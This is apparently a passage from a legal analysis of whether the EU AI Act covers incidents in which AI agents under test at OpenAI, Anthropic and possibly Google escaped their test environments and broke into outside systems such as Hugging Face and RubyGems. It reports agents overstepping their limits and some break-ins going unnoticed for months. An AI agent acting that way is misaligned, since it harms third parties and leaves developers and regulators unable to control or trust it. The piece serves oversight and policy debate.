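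On the other hand, it would be odd to treat careless companies better than careful ones. A company that plans to test a high-risk agent on real people needs an approved plan, while a company whose agent reaches outside systems by accident would keep its exemption. A court could avoid this result by looking at where the agent acted rather than at what the company had planned.

The argument would be much stronger if a developer had deliberately given its agent internet access. Google's test may have been closer to this, since its model found information online, but it is unclear whether Google intended that. Anthropic has called for a discussion about whether internet access makes tests realistic enough to justify the risk. Developers who decide the risk is justified will find it harder to describe their tests as simulations.

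Even if the Commission won this argument, it would still need to find a duty that the developer had breached, because Article 60's conditions for real-world tests apply only to high-risk systems.

### Did the developers fail to assess the risks?

The duties in Article 55 fit these cases best. Article 55(1)(b) requires providers of models with systemic risk to assess and reduce the risks that may stem from a model's "development", as well as from its release and use. Stanciuc reports that people familiar with the matter told Bloomberg the incidents could count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research.

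This wording helps the Commission because it is in an article, not a recital. Opponents can reply that it specifies which risks existing providers should consider and doesn't make a company a provider before it releases a model. That reply works only for models that were not yet on the market.

| Model | When Article 55 would apply | Strength of the Commission's case |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | If OpenAI had released it in the EU before the test | Fairly strong |
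| Opus 4.7 and Mythos 5 | If Anthropic had released them in the EU before the runs | Depends on dates that Anthropic has not published |
| Anthropic's internal research model | If it is a version of a released model, or if the duties begin during training and Anthropic planned to release it | Uncertain |
| OpenAI's internal prototype | If it is a version of a released model | Weak |

OpenAI might object that it tested GPT-5.6 Sol with fewer safeguards than the version it sells. The Commission can answer that it treats all versions from one pre-training run as the same model. That answer could also apply to the prototype if it came from the same run as GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI describes the two as comparable in scale, but that doesn't show whether they share a run. If they don't, the prototype was never on the market and was never going to be, and Scannell and Küsters are probably right about it.

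The Commission would also have to show that a company's risk assessment was inadequate, and an incident alone doesn't prove that. In OpenAI's case, the Commission could point to the 27 June alert and the decision to continue the evaluation. In Anthropic's case, some of the break-ins went unnoticed for up to three months. Anthropic writes that checking all routes to the internet before the tests and monitoring the logs in real time would have helped reveal the problem sooner.

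A break-in at three companies may not be a systemic risk in itself, since the definition requires effects on a much larger scale. But it is evidence of how likely a larger accident is. Signatories of the code of practice must always examine certain risks, including loss of control and large-scale cyberattacks.

Timing is another problem for the Commission. The duties in Article 55 have applied since August 2025, but the Commission could not fine breaches until 2 August 2026. The known incidents at OpenAI and Anthropic all happened before that date. EU law normally rules out a penalty for conduct that carried none at the time, so the Commission would need to rely on failures that continued into August 2026 or began later.

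The Commission's safest approach would therefore be to examine what the companies did after the incidents. It could ask whether OpenAI updated its risk assessment for GPT-5.6 Sol after learning what the model had done. That question concerns a released model, and the Commission could fine OpenAI for any failure that continued after 2 August. Harshvardhan Pandit, the Trinity College researcher, told Soares that regulators could examine whether companies are keeping the promises they made in the code. OpenAI and Anthropic have promised to reassess their risks after serious incidents and to add safeguards when a risk is no longer acceptable.

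Brando Benifei, who led the European Parliament's negotiations on the Act, believes the Commission has the powers it needs but the AI Office lacks political backing, resources and expertise. He told Soares that the AI Office can get access to models, run its own evaluations, require companies to reduce risks, and restrict or recall dangerous models "placed on the EU market". That wording limits restrictions and recalls to released models. The AI Office can use its other powers more widely in practice, because OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all sell models in the EU and must answer questions about how they manage risks.

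Gianmarco Gori, the Brussels legal researcher, is more doubtful. He told Soares that the Act is product legislation built around release, and that applying the AI Office's powers to unreleased models raises "complex interpretive questions". The Commission can justify its requests for information by the companies' other models, so Gori's point doesn't contradict Benifei on those requests. But it is a good reason to doubt that the Commission could fine a company for how it tested a model that never reached the market.

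### Did the companies have to report the incidents?

If Article 55 applied to a model, its provider had to report serious incidents to the AI Office without undue delay. Signatories to the code of practice promise to send a first report within five days of learning that their model led to a serious cybersecurity breach. Anthropic identified its three incidents on 24 July, so the report would have been due by 29 July, the day before the company published its statement.

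The break-in at Hugging Face seems serious enough to qualify. OpenAI called it an "unprecedented cyber incident", and the models also compromised parts of OpenAI's own research infrastructure. RubyGems is a harder case. The attack kept new users out for four days and caused a good deal of work, but it is unclear whether anyone lost data or money. The wiki is harder still, because the agents mostly wrote posts on a site that nobody was using. The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks* concludes that the incident doesn't fit neatly into the code's categories of security breaches and serious harm.

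### Why the high-risk rules would not decide these cases

The high-risk rules don't apply to any agent until December 2027, and they would not have covered these incidents even if they had been in force. Whether an agent is high-risk depends on its intended purpose, regardless of how much damage it does. Solving hacking exercises is not one of the uses listed in Annex III. Attacking a power grid during a test would not make an agent high-risk either, because the annex's critical infrastructure category covers only safety components.

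Suppose instead that in 2028 the software company tests its unreleased hiring agent on invented nurses, and the agent gets into a real hospital's personnel files. This agent does have a high-risk purpose, but the company doesn't need to complete the conformity assessment until release, and Article 73's duty to report serious incidents covers only systems on the EU market. Article 2(8) would still exempt the test unless an authority could show that it had become a test in real-world conditions.

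If the company later wanted to sell the agent, its risk management under Article 9 would have to address the serious risk the incident revealed. The high-risk rules would never apply if the company abandoned the agent.

### Other laws that apply during testing

Article 2(8) exempts testing only from the AI Act, so developers must still follow other laws.

Breaking into a computer system is a crime in every EU country, but the EU's 2013 directive on attacks against information systems only requires countries to punish intentional access. Prosecutors would struggle to prove intent against a company that believed its test environment was closed. A legal non-profit has sued OpenAI in San Francisco under California's computer crime law over the Hugging Face incident. OpenAI calls the suit completely without merit, according to Bot Mutiny.

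If an agent obtains personal data covered by data protection law, the organisation whose systems were breached must normally notify its data protection authority within 72 hours of becoming aware of the breach. The two organisations that Anthropic reached had not noticed the break-ins until then, so they could not have reported them earlier.

Product liability law is less likely to help. Gori notes that under the EU's new Product Liability Directive, a manufacturer can argue that a product left its control against its will. He asks whether it is enough for a company to say that it didn't want this to happen, or whether regulators should examine what it did to prevent it. The directive covers only products released after 9 December 2026. Only natural persons can claim compensation, so a company such as Hugging Face would have to sue under national liability law, where it might need to prove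 that the developer was careless.

### How the reporting gap could be closed

Küsters points out that the public knows only what two companies were willing to disclose about the Hugging Face incident. He wants the Commission to clarify how developers should report serious incidents that occur in pre-release tests. It could do this in the code of practice, in guidance on Article 55 or through a separate mechanism. He draws a comparison with aviation, where independent investigators examine accidents on test flights as well as on flights by certified aircraft.

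A change to the code would probably be the quickest option, but it would bind only the companies that sign it. Guidance would apply to all providers, but it can't create a duty for unreleased models if Article 55 doesn't contain one. Only Parliament and the Council could settle the matter, for example by requiring developers to report any test in which an agent enters an outside system, which could leave all other testing exempt. Benifei also wants clearer rules and deterrent fines, but no ban on research.

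OpenAI said in September that it would publish a voluntary framework for reporting misalignment within weeks, and that "we and the larger AI community do not yet have a clear standard" for such reports, according to Euronews (2026). Tyler Johnston of the Midas Project, which monitors AI companies, told Fortune (2026) that "voluntary disclosure has its limits". He pointed out that the transparency laws passed so far in the United States would not cover these events, and called for broader ones. The RubyGems attack supports his view, since outsiders revealed OpenAI's role in it four months later.

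A duty to report would work only if developers noticed the incidents. Willison thinks OpenAI either knew about the RubyGems incident and kept quiet or could not tell from its records that its agents were responsible. A reporting duty would address only the first problem. Anthropic found its own incidents only because it reviewed old test runs after OpenAI's disclosure. The experts on the Scientific Panel fear that many other incidents go unreported, according to Bot Mutiny's summary of the Euronews report. A useful rule would therefore also require developers to record what their agents do during tests and to check those records regularly for contact with outside systems.
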